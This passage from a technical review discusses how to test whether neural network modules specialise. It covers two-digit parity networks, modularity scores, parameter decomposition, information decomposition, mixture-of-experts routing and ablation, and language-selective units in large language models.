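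Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so removing the motion block almost eliminated the network's ability to report motion. The residual block mattered to both tasks, which suggests that part of the computation was shared or duplicated.

These networks also show why activity patterns alone are weak evidence of function. Saha and colleagues identified two directions in the hidden state, the one that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each direction explained about 77 per cent of the variation in the evidence it predicted, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

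### Could the map create the separation?

A flexible enough map can show structure in a network that has learned nothing, so the linear results need controls. For each of the ten motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the learned map but in different directions. They also trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The average index was 0.261 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for the random ones and 0.010 for those trained on shuffled answers. No control map scored as high as the learned map for the same network.

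They also tried to separate tasks that share much of their computation, such as choosing the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks, so a flexible map does not automatically produce a double dissociation.

The evidence is less complete for the tanh networks trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues ran the shuffled control on the motion and colour networks but not on these. The score of 0.47 is also the highest across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried. They started the linear map from the learned rotation and kept the version that caused the largest selective losses during training, so selection may account for some of the increase from 0.37. But the overlapping tasks had the same advantages and still scored close to zero, so selection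 is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Saha and colleagues report no tests on untrained networks. Such a test would reveal little about this index, because an untrained network is already close to chance and has little accuracy to lose. It would be more useful for their experiments on pretrained image models, where they looked for separate blocks for an image's content and its artistic style. They scored these blocks by finding each image's nearest neighbours within a block, without removing anything from the running model. In Swin-Base, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. With sets of units, the ratio was only 1.1. Shuffling the labels brought the ratio for the linear map close to 1, so the map could not separate arbitrary categories. But colour and texture are present in the image, and a linear map might separate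 them from content in an untrained model too.

### Looking for components in the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead of the activations, without starting from a given set of modules or sub-tasks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) writes the network's weights as a sum of components:

weights = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Unlike a mask, which keeps or deletes a whole weight, this can divide one weight among several components. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has these weights:

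| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 = 2 + 1 | 1 = 2 − 1 |
| Second output | 1 = 2 − 1 | 3 = 2 + 1 |

The first component consists of the four 2s and responds only to the sum of the inputs. The second consists of the 1s and −1s and responds only to their difference. A researcher can therefore remove the second component without changing the output when both inputs are 1, and the first when the inputs are 1 and −1. No mask could separate these components, because every weight belongs partly to both.

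The method has three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple. The original version estimates which components matter most for an input and trains those few to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) has the same aims. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it is more practical because it uses smaller components and learns to predict which of them each input needs. Each small component reads one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output, like the two in the example.

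A few components can reproduce a network's output without reflecting how the network works. For example, a researcher could build a lookup table by inventing a separate component for every training example, choosing its weights to give the right output, and marking all the others as unnecessary for that example. To rule this out, the methods require that the output stay the same even when the researcher removes only some of the unnecessary components, or removes them partway. A lookup table fails this test because leaving in the components for other examples would make the output wrong.

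There are too many combinations to test them all. The stochastic method samples them at random, while Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also search for the combinations that do the most damage. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 components available to the method, about 10,000 were active, and the model needed 205 on average at each token. The number in use hardly changed across several decompositions with different limits on the number of components, which suggests that the method was not simply splitting components into smaller pieces when the limit allowed more.

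The decomposition is only approximate. With only the necessary components kept at each token, the model's error on new text rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. A more serious weakness is that some combinations of supposedly unnecessary components matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from the original ones, on a scale where 0 means no change. The difference was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a search can add up tiny effects from many unused components, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

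They also found that one pair of components in the second layer directs attention to the most recent tokens. The pair's weights span several attention heads, and removing its contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them substantially. Treating each head as a separate module would have split this function into several pieces.

The same weights can be written as a sum of components in many ways, some easier to interpret than others. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses the network's activations to narrow the choice, tying each component to a feature that it reads or writes. The paper compares this method with Bushnaq and colleagues' on one weight matrix from each of three language models. A language model judge saw four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the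 odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. On Qwen3-8B, the judge succeeded 57 per cent of the time with the new method and 22 per cent with the older one. On the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 68 and 37 per cent.

However, the new method does not require that unnecessary components can be removed in any combination, because including this requirement gave mixed or worse results. Its components are easier to interpret, but they have not passed the check that rules out a lookup table.

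After finding a network's components, a researcher must still decide which of them make up a module. Recognising a digit would probably take many components as small as these. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster them into larger parts but rarely used it. If the two-digit network were decomposed, a researcher would have to group the components that together recognise the first digit, then test that group by removing it or running it alone.

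## How shared inputs, communication and time affect specialisation

Béna and Goodman built the two-digit network to test whether modular wiring makes modules specialise. They trained networks with different numbers of connections between the modules and measured how specialised each module became. In the main experiment of the 2025 paper, each module has 25 units, so the number of connections in each direction ranges from 1 to 625.

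### Calculating Q for two modules

Q compares the connections inside modules with the number that random wiring would put there. Suppose each module has n units, and each unit connects to every unit in its own module, including itself. A fraction p of the n² possible connections runs in each direction between the modules. The total number of connections is then

M = 2n² + 2pn² = 2n²(1 + p).

Each unit sends n connections within its module and, on average, pn to the other one, so it sends n(1 + p) in total and receives the same number. If someone rewired the network at random but kept these totals, the expected number of connections from any unit to any other would be

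n(1 + p) × n(1 + p) / M = (1 + p) / 2.

Inside the modules there are 2n² possible connections, and all of them exist. Each exceeds its expected value by 1 − (1 + p)/2, or (1 − p)/2. Q adds up this excess and divides by the total number of connections:

Q = 2n² × (1 − p)/2 ÷ 2n²(1 + p) = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

For modules of 25 units, this gives:

| Connections each way | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |
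| 6 | about 0.01 | 0.490 |
| about 62 | 0.1 | 0.409 |
| about 312 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 625 | 1 | 0 |

With two equal modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5. Q depends on the fraction of possible connections between the modules that are present, not their number. At a Q of 0.49, modules of 25 units have about 6 connections in each direction, while modules of 100 units have 100. The parity rule requires only one bit in each direction, so a network with a high Q can still have far more connections between its modules than the task requires.

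### The specialisation score and its blind spots

The 2025 score for a whole network, F, combines the specialisation of its two modules. In an invented example, a probe on module 1 predicts the first digit correctly 91 per cent of the time and the second 28 per cent. Rescaled so that chance (10 per cent) is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, these accuracies become 0.9 and 0.2. Module 1's specialisation, F₁, is the difference between them, 0.7.

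If the accuracies for module 2 are 46 and 91 per cent, they rescale to 0.4 and 0.9, so F₂ is −0.5. The score for the whole network is

F = |F₁ − F₂| / 2 = |0.7 + 0.5| / 2 = 0.6.

Very different networks can get the same score. The table shows some extreme cases, in which a probe can either read a digit perfectly or do no better than chance:

| Readable from module 1 | Readable from module 2 | F₁ | F₂ | F |
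|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | Second digit | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both digits | Second digit | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both digits | Both digits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither digit | Neither digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both digits | Neither digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First digit | First digit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, both modules are fully specialised, but in the same digit. In 2021 Béna and Goodman acknowledged that their earlier formula could not distinguish a module that is good at both digits from one that is bad at both. They checked the separate scores and reported that this did not affect their results. Anyone who uses F on another network needs to make the same check.

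### How specialisation changes with Q

In the 2021 experiment, with 100 units in each module, the bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. The weight-mask measure rose from the start, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, all three showed little or no specialisation. The 2025 paper replaced the weight masks with ablation and the bottleneck test with module probing. It again found only weak specialisation when Q was just above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply as Q neared its maximum.

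Some of this sharpness comes from Q itself, because for modules of 100 units the last hundredth of its scale covers everything from 100 connections in each direction down to one. The relationship was easier to see when Béna and Goodman plotted specialisation against p on a logarithmic scale.

The measures agree on the overall trend but not on where the rise begins. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because very sparse wiring could raise all of them even in untrained networks. Moderately sparse wiring also favours specialisation, so the low scores there mean that training did not keep the digits separate. The finding that moderately modular wiring is not enough for specialisation is therefore more secure than the finding that training produces specialisation when connections are very sparse.

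The most specialised networks in the 2025 paper may recognise digits but hardly compare their parities. In the supplement, Béna and Goodman report that 25-unit networks with the sparsest connections reached only about 60 per cent accuracy on the parity task, which they describe as slightly above chance. A network that ignored parity and always reported the second digit would also score 60 per cent on random pairs. The 2021 networks are better evidence that specialised modules can work together, because Béna and Goodman checked that all of them performed well on the whole task. Those networks had larger modules, and their training method could replace weak connections between modules with new ones.

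### Inputs, module size and competing outputs

The 2025 paper also compares three designs. In the first, each module receives its own image and has its own readout. In the second, the modules still receive separate images but share a readout. In the third, both modules receive both images and share a readout.

Modules specialised much more when each received a separate image than when both received both images. With separate images, module 1 can get information about the second digit only from module 2, so the number of connections between them was the main influence. When both modules received both images, the number of units mattered more. Béna and Goodman explain that modules too small to recognise both digits have to divide the work. Larger modules can each recognise both, and the task does not penalise this duplication.

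A five-unit bottleneck between each module and the readout also increased specialisation. The readout receives only five numbers from each module, so it can do less of the recognition itself and the modules have to do more. Specialisation was also higher when the modules received handwritten letters from two different sets instead of digits from the same set. Learning to recognise one set of letters helps less with the other, and a module needs more capacity to handle both.

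Separate readouts, which compete to give the answer, reduced specialisation. One module often came to give most of the answers. If module 1 always gives the answer, it has to output 3 for the pair 0 and 3, so module 2 must send it the whole second digit, not just its parity. A probe can then read both digits from module 1 but perhaps only the second from module 2, which would give an F of 0.5.

The modules in this example have clearly different roles, since one makes the decision and the other supplies information. Béna and Goodman accept that this could count as specialisation, although their measures do not detect it. They did record how often each module made the decision during training, which is a simple way to find a division of labour that does not follow the two digits. More densely connected networks relied more on a single module. Measured specialisation also depends heavily on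 which sub-tasks are listed, and the same network could look highly specialised if "choose which digit to report" were one of them.

### Correlated digits

Béna and Goodman also varied how often the two digits were the same, and found that specialisation fell as equal pairs became more common. They explain that each digit then carries a lot of information about the other, but this shared information affects the score as well as the network. Suppose the digits are equal in 55 per cent of pairs, and module 1 encodes only the first digit. A probe trained to identify the second digit can output the first and be correct 55 per cent of the time. This rescales to 0.5, so module 1 gets a specialisation of at most 0.5 even though it has received nothing from module 2.

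*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that avoids this problem. For each unit, it calculates how much the unit's activity reveals about one variable when all the others are known. In the two-digit network, a researcher could take only the pairs whose first digit is 0 and test whether a probe on module 1 can still identify the second digit. If the probe does no better than guessing the most common second digit, the module's apparent information about that digit came from the correlation.

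Their theory also suggests that the amount of correlation may matter less than which combinations of values occur. They consider units whose activity cannot be negative and ask which encoding uses the least energy, measured by squared activity. Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each average 0 and go down to −1. A unit that encodes one of them needs a constant of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero. Two such units therefore have a fixed cost of 1² + 1² = 2. A single mixed unit that encodes s₁ + s₂ needs a constant b large enough for the lowest sum:

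- If both variables can be −1 at once, b is 2 and the fixed cost is 4, so separate units are cheaper.
- If the lowest sum in the data is −1.2, b is 1.2 and the fixed cost is 1.44, so the mixed unit is cheaper.

The varying part of the activity adds the same penalty in both cases, so the fixed penalty determines which encoding is best. One extreme example in the data can therefore change the result. For linear networks that reconstruct their inputs, Dorrell and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which every unit in the best encoding responds to only one variable. They found similar patterns in nonlinear networks. Removing extreme combinations of the variables caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left those combinations in place.

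This suggests an experiment on the two-digit network, though it does not directly predict what happens there, because the network's tanh units can be negative and its digits are categories without a natural lowest value. Béna and Goodman made equal pairs more common, which leaves every combination possible until all pairs are equal. Comparing networks trained on such data with networks trained on data that have the same level of statistical dependence but exclude some combinations would show whether the range of combinations matters here too.

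### From one time step to the next

The results so far give each network a single score, but a module's specialisation can change over time. Module 1's state at the first time step cannot depend on module 2, because no signal has arrived yet. When the modules receive separate images, module 1 can only get information about the second digit later. Béna and Goodman therefore measured each module's specialisation at every time step, in networks with separate images and a shared readout. They also controlled when the modules could communicate.

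When the images stayed the same throughout, the modules were specialised until they communicated. In networks with many connections, specialisation then dropped at once and did not fall further. The proposed explanation is that all the information in a fixed image is available from the start, so the modules gain little from exchanging information more than once.

They tested this by adding noise that changed at every step. They mixed each image with random parts of a few others, so each new version provided more evidence about the digit. In densely connected networks, specialisation now kept falling after the first exchange, especially with more noise. This fits the explanation, because continued communication between the modules was now useful.

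In a third experiment, each module saw only noise until its digit appeared at a random time:

| Digits visible so far | Module 1 | Module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not specialised | Not specialised |
| First only | Specialises in the first digit | Starts to specialise in the first digit |
| Both | Favours the first digit, then becomes less specialised | Favours the second digit, then becomes less specialised |

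If the second digit appears first, the roles reverse. The changes were faster in networks with more connections. Béna and Goodman conclude that specialisation follows the total information a module has received about each digit.

The same module can specialise in one digit at one step and the other digit later, even though the weights do not change during these trials. A claim that module 2 specialises in the second digit therefore has to specify the time step and the inputs the network has received. A test at the last step may find little specialisation in modules that recognised their digits separately and then shared the results. If module 2 contains information about the first digit because module 1 sent it, module 2 did not necessarily recognise that digit.

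### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

When both modules receive both images, it may not be possible to say which one contains a given digit. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, makes this problem precise. It starts from mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, apply it to small networks. For two sources, such as the states of the two modules, the equations are

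information in module 1 = R + U₁

information in module 2 = R + U₂

information in both together = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is redundant information, which either module provides by itself. U₁ and U₂ are each unique information, which only one of the modules provides. S is synergistic information, which is available only from both modules together.

Suppose the question is whether the first digit is odd. The answer carries one bit of information if odd and even digits are equally common. In one network, only module 1 encodes the answer. In another, both modules do. In a third, module 1 encodes whether the pen strokes are thick, and module 2 encodes whether the digit is "thick and odd, or thin and even". If thickness is unrelated to parity and half the digits are thick, neither module alone carries any information about parity, but together they give the exact answer.

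| Network | Module 1 alone (bits) | Module 2 alone (bits) | Both (bits) | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only module 1 encodes parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| Both encode parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Thickness and combination | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

The tests of specialisation measure different parts of this total. An ideal probe on module 1 would recover R + U₁. If a researcher removed module 1 and fitted the best possible readout to module 2, the information lost would be

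(R + U₁ + U₂ + S) − (R + U₂) = U₁ + S.

Probing therefore counts redundant information (R) but misses synergistic information (S), while removing a module measures synergistic information but misses redundant information. In the redundant network, a probe finds parity in both modules, yet removing either one loses no information about it. Probes find parity in neither module of the synergistic network, where removing either one destroys it. The two measures differ by R − S, so they match if both are zero. Real tests approximate these measures, since they use accuracy instead of bits and the ablation test does not refit its readout.

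With separate images and few connections, most of the information about each digit is unique to one module, so the three measures should agree. Béna and Goodman compared all three in this design, but they report their later results, including those for shared images, mainly with module probing. It is therefore less certain that the measures agree in designs where redundancy and synergy are more likely, such as those with shared images.

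The three equations contain four unknowns, so a researcher has to define one of them separately. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that subtracting ordinary mutual information terms cannot provide this definition, so the researcher must choose axioms for it. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022), which applies the decomposition to neural networks, defines redundancy using only probabilities, but another definition could divide the same total differently.

 

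*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) applies the decomposition to neural networks and defines redundancy using only probabilities. Another definition could divide the same total differently.

Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on two tasks, copying the first of two inputs and reporting whether the inputs differ. The second task requires the same kind of comparison as the parity rule and is purely synergistic, because neither input alone gives any information about the answer. Dropout increased redundancy on both tasks. This supports Lange and colleagues' explanation that dropout encourages units to become near-copies of one another.

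Proca and colleagues then removed units one by one, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic units first did more damage, particularly on the comparison task. After training with dropout, networks that copied an input could lose about half of these units without getting worse, but networks that compared inputs remained sensitive to their removal. A unit whose removal greatly reduces performance may therefore supply one part of a combination rather than perform a sub-task by itself.

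### When training separates modules

Mathematical work on simpler networks helps to explain why specialisation is hard to produce. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies linear networks, whose units output weighted sums of their inputs without applying a nonlinear function. Each item in the data has a few features, such as size, shape and colour, and a unique label. The network has to output some of the features and something specific to the item. It could predict the output features from the input features alone, which would work for new items, or it could rely partly on the labels.

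Three binary features give eight possible items. A network that uses only the features needs three suitable examples to learn the rule, and four random examples are enough 91 per cent of the time. A network that relies on the labels has to be trained on all eight items.

The researchers derived how the network learns each pattern that links inputs to outputs. The strength of a pattern at time t is

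a(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) × e^(−2st/τ)),

where a₀ is its starting strength, s is how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs in the data, d is how much the inputs vary along it, and τ sets the speed of learning. The strength grows from a₀ to s/d, and a larger s makes it grow sooner. In an undivided network, one of these patterns mixes features and labels, so the network cannot learn the feature rule without also learning to use the labels. Giving the two kinds of output separate modules removes only part of the mixing. The modules specialise fully only if their inputs are separate too.

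The researchers found a similar effect in a nonlinear network given images of three handwritten digits. It had to identify each digit and also classify the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of 1,000 categories. When the two tasks shared layers, learning the whole numbers interfered with identifying the digits. When each task had its own layers, the network identified the digits almost perfectly, even in new images.

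This fits the two-digit results, since separate images with no connections would be a perfect division and every added connection weakens it. But the theory concerns features that occur together in the data, and a linear network could not compare parities. The theory supports the general point that even a slightly imperfect division can prevent full specialisation, but it does not predict the Q at which specialisation should rise.

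*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to networks whose units output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network receives an item and one of three contexts, and has to list the item's properties, some of which apply in every context and others in only one. Training produced one group of units that was active in all three contexts and three groups that were each active in two, so no unit was active in only one context.

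This happens because a group that is active in more contexts learns from more examples, so it reduces the error sooner and leaves less for other groups to learn. The researchers proved that no other arrangement available to this network learns faster, though they used simulations to compare the last two candidates. With four or five contexts, each of the smaller groups was active in all but one context. The same effect may explain why large modules that receive both images do not specialise, although the two-digit task has no contexts of this kind.

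The starting weights can also matter. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed a linear network with two hidden units that could both learn the same task. For each unit, they define

imbalance = (output weight)² − (sum of the squared input weights).

Training does not change a unit's imbalance. With standardised inputs, the speed of learning depends on √(4s² + imbalance²), so if s is 1, an imbalance of 3 raises this value from 2 to about 3.6. If one unit has a much larger imbalance than the other, it can finish learning before the other begins, leaving no error for the second unit to correct. The second unit then stays nearly inactive. If the imbalances are similar, the units share the task.

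Specialisation here means that one unit does all the work, which differs from two modules each processing different digits. But the result shows that networks with identical wiring and data can divide their work differently. Béna and Goodman (2021) drew all their starting weights from the same range, so their results do not show what would happen if one module started with an advantage.

### Beyond two small modules

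The two-digit network is a counterexample to the claim that modular wiring always makes modules specialise. Neuroscientists therefore cannot infer specialised functions from a brain's wiring diagram alone, even if its Q is fairly high. But the experiment does not establish a threshold of Q for other networks. Béna and Goodman suggest that specialisation may need such sparse connections between modules because the modules have to exchange only one bit. If a task required them to exchange more, specialisation might appear at a lower Q. They propose varying the amount exchanged, which would test this explanation directly.

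Competition during training, like very sparse wiring, can produce specialised modules. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, cite the two-module result and divide a layer of an image classifier into between 4 and 16 modules, keeping only the most active one for each image. Training rewards both a clear choice for each image and balanced use of the modules across images. Rewarding balance prevents one module from taking over, as one of the competing readouts often did in the two-digit network.

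The classifier was trained on 100 classes of photographs, and its accuracy was within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance, although the training did not assign categories to modules.

Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version in which all the modules stayed active. These modules specialised too, but they relied on one another and did not work well when only one remained active, whereas modules that had been active alone during training could work alone afterwards. Measuring which images activate a module would not have revealed this difference, which came from what each module received from the others during training.

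## Experts, attention heads and language regions in large models

Many large language models, like Rossigneux and Haroun's classifier, activate only a few modules at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain dozens of small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Despite their name, the experts may not each have their own subject, because ordinary training adjusts them all together to predict the next token. The doubts about module 1 in the two-digit network therefore apply to them too.

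### What an expert receives and what it does

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router scores the experts on the basis of the stream and runs only those with the highest scores. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the layer's output as

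y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x),

where x is the stream, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is 0 for every expert the router did not select. All the experts in a layer read the same x, so none receives a private signal from another. But x already contains what the experts in earlier layers added, so it is the counterpart of C·g(t−1) in the two-digit network.

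An expert can specialise in the tokens it receives or in what it computes from them. An expert that received only legal texts but computed the same function as all the others would be completely specialised in its routing but not in its computation. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may add almost nothing to the residual stream, so they examine what each expert adds. They used a language model to label hundreds of experts based on the texts that activated each one most, and concluded that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Because the whole model was running, this is evidence about what experts contribute within the full model.

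Studies of routing alone find less clear specialisation. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted its selection were spread across many unrelated topics. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows similarities between the model's internal states, which need not match human categories.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, compared routing across nine subject areas in three models. The experts with the most routing weight were largely the same in every subject. In the layers they list, groups of two to five experts received 30 to 71 per cent of the weight. However, they normally recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. If the multiple-choice prompts ended in the same words, that shared wording could explain some of the agreement between subjects.

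Wang, Xu and colleagues then switched off one layer's group of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and shared its routing weight among the remaining experts, without retraining the model. Correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the layer, and the model gave no answer more than a third of the time. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the model had evidently stopped answering normally. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off random experts or other experts that the router used equally often.

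The choice of comparison can matter a great deal. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B gave a perplexity of 59.9, while removing three others gave 8.7. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The first three were in layers 1 to 3 and the others in layer 47, so depth could explain some of the difference. Experts whose removal does so much damage may simply do something that many tasks need.

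Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They scored each neuron inside the experts by

importance = √( sum over tokens of (g × a)² ) × ‖w‖,

where g is the expert's routing weight, a is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights through which it writes to the stream. In each of six models, they selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, on average, while samples on different subjects shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random sets would share about 6 per cent.

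Samples on the same subject could share important neurons just because they use the same experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert supplied as many neurons as it actually did, but the neurons were picked at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the samples also tended to share neurons within experts. Most experts contained important neurons for several subjects. Experts with more than their share of one subject's neurons also tended to receive more of that subject's tokens, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67. Part of this correlation arises because the importance score includes routing. After the researchers adjusted for how often the router chose each expert, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

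An expert may therefore be a poor choice of module, because neurons that serve the same subject are split between experts. The importance score measures the size of a contribution, not its effect, but the researchers also ablated a subject's top neurons and report that the model relies on them.

### Running a model on a few experts

Discarding most of the experts tests whether the remaining ones can do a task without them. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) ran this test on two models with the same design, each with 128 experts per layer, of which 8 are active for each token. For each subject, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on a few examples, kept the top ones in every layer, and discarded the rest. They left the attention layers in place. Tokens that would have gone to a discarded expert went to the best-scoring remaining one, so another expert's output replaced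 the missing output, rather than zero or an average.

The standard model lost about 10 percentage points when it kept a quarter of its experts and 15 when it kept an eighth. The full model scored only about 42 per cent on one of the main tests, a four-option exam covering many subjects, so losing 10 points there would remove more than half of its advantage over guessing. Fine-tuning the reduced model did not change the overall pattern, so retraining did not make up for the missing experts.

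The second model, EMO, lost only about 1 point with a quarter of the experts and 3 with an eighth. Unlike in the first model's training, the router first chose a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document had to use experts from that pool. The pool size varied at random from 8 to all 127 experts available to the router. With a fixed pool size, the model did well only with subsets of that size.

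EMO's experts could work without the others because they had often done so during training. The standard model's experts had not, so their failure when used alone does not show that they contributed nothing to the subject in the full model. When the researchers grouped tokens by routing, the standard model's groups were mostly kinds of word, such as prepositions and proper names, while EMO's were subjects, such as health and politics. With randomly chosen experts, both models' performance soon fell to chance as the sets shrank, so EMO's experts were not simply interchangeable.

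Wang, Bhagia and Min also fine-tuned 32 of EMO's experts in isolation and then put them back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not match the 32 experts alone. An ability that a group of experts has in isolation may therefore be only partly available in the full model, perhaps because the router sends some tokens to other experts.

### Experts trained apart

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained experts separately and joined them afterwards so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. They started with a model trained on public text and made two copies of its feedforward layers, the parts that experts replace. They froze one copy as the public expert and trained the other on a single private collection, such as mathematics or news, keeping the attention layers frozen too. Each new expert also learned its own row of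 router weights, so the researchers could join all the experts by stacking the rows.

The mathematics expert was trained with the public expert but not the news expert. Removing an input usually creates an unfamiliar situation, but here removing the news expert brings the mathematics expert closer to its training conditions. The mathematics expert was never trained alone, however, and it may depend on the public expert and the frozen attention layers.

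The shared training partner made a large difference. These are the scores for a version with public, mathematics, educational and code experts, before any further training of the router:

| Model | Average over all tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Joined experts, trained beside the public expert | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| Joined experts, trained without this coordination | 38.8 | 19.3 |

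A network trained only on mathematics may learn a lot about the subject and still contribute little when joined to other networks. The paper also gives scores for "individual experts", including 50.4 on mathematics, but these experts appear to be complete models, each trained on one collection and with its own attention layers, so the scores don't measure what a FlexOlmo expert can do by itself.

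In the full version, with eight experts, removing the news expert without any retraining lowered the quality of generated news articles and barely affected other tasks. This is good evidence that the expert contributed specifically to news, and its training history makes disruption a less likely explanation for the drop than usual. But the expert was not the only source of the ability. The public model alone scored 76.0 on news generation, compared with 80.7 for the complete model, even though its builders had excluded news from its training data. An expert's training data therefore does not establish which abilities depend on that expert.

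### Finding language regions

Neuroscientists often locate a brain region by comparing activity in two conditions, a procedure called a functional localiser. To find language areas, they compare a person's brain activity when reading sentences with that when reading strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same procedure to language models. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and selected the units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the top 1 per cent is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

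Ablating these units severely impaired language in ten models. After the ablation, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were ablated instead. Ablating even 0.125 per cent of the units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The selected units also responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or computer code.

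The rest of each network kept running without retraining, so the experiment tests what the selected units contribute to the working model. It does not test whether they could process language alone, or show that they serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input and so fails at any task given in words. This is a single dissociation at best, and the units might be permissive, meaning that everything the model does depends on them without their being specific to any of it.

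The choice of units adds to the doubt. Each unit is a position in the residual stream after a layer, so it holds the sum of what many earlier components added there. Ablating it deletes all their contributions to that position. Units chosen for large differences in activity may also be more active in general than random ones, so a fairer control would match the two groups for overall activity.

The method worked less well for other abilities. The researchers looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for units for understanding other minds by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablation gave evidence of specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models and for understanding other minds in four.

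Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these two tests on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, some of which also process images. They compared the damage from zeroing the selected units with the damage from zeroing random units and the least active units. Zeroing the selected units did not do significantly more damage on any of six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units did the most damage. On the social tasks, zeroing the reasoning units did more damage than zeroing the social units. They did not retest the language units, so their findings do not challenge the original result for language.

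Other work suggests that which language units are found also depends on the method. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) searched 17 models for units specific to Chinese or English, ranking them by activation multiplied by gradient. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 of them ablating the English units did not clearly hurt English more than Chinese. This asymmetry reversed with a different ranking method. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), disturbing random units matched the errors of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, as closely as disturbing localised units did, at least when all patients were pooled.

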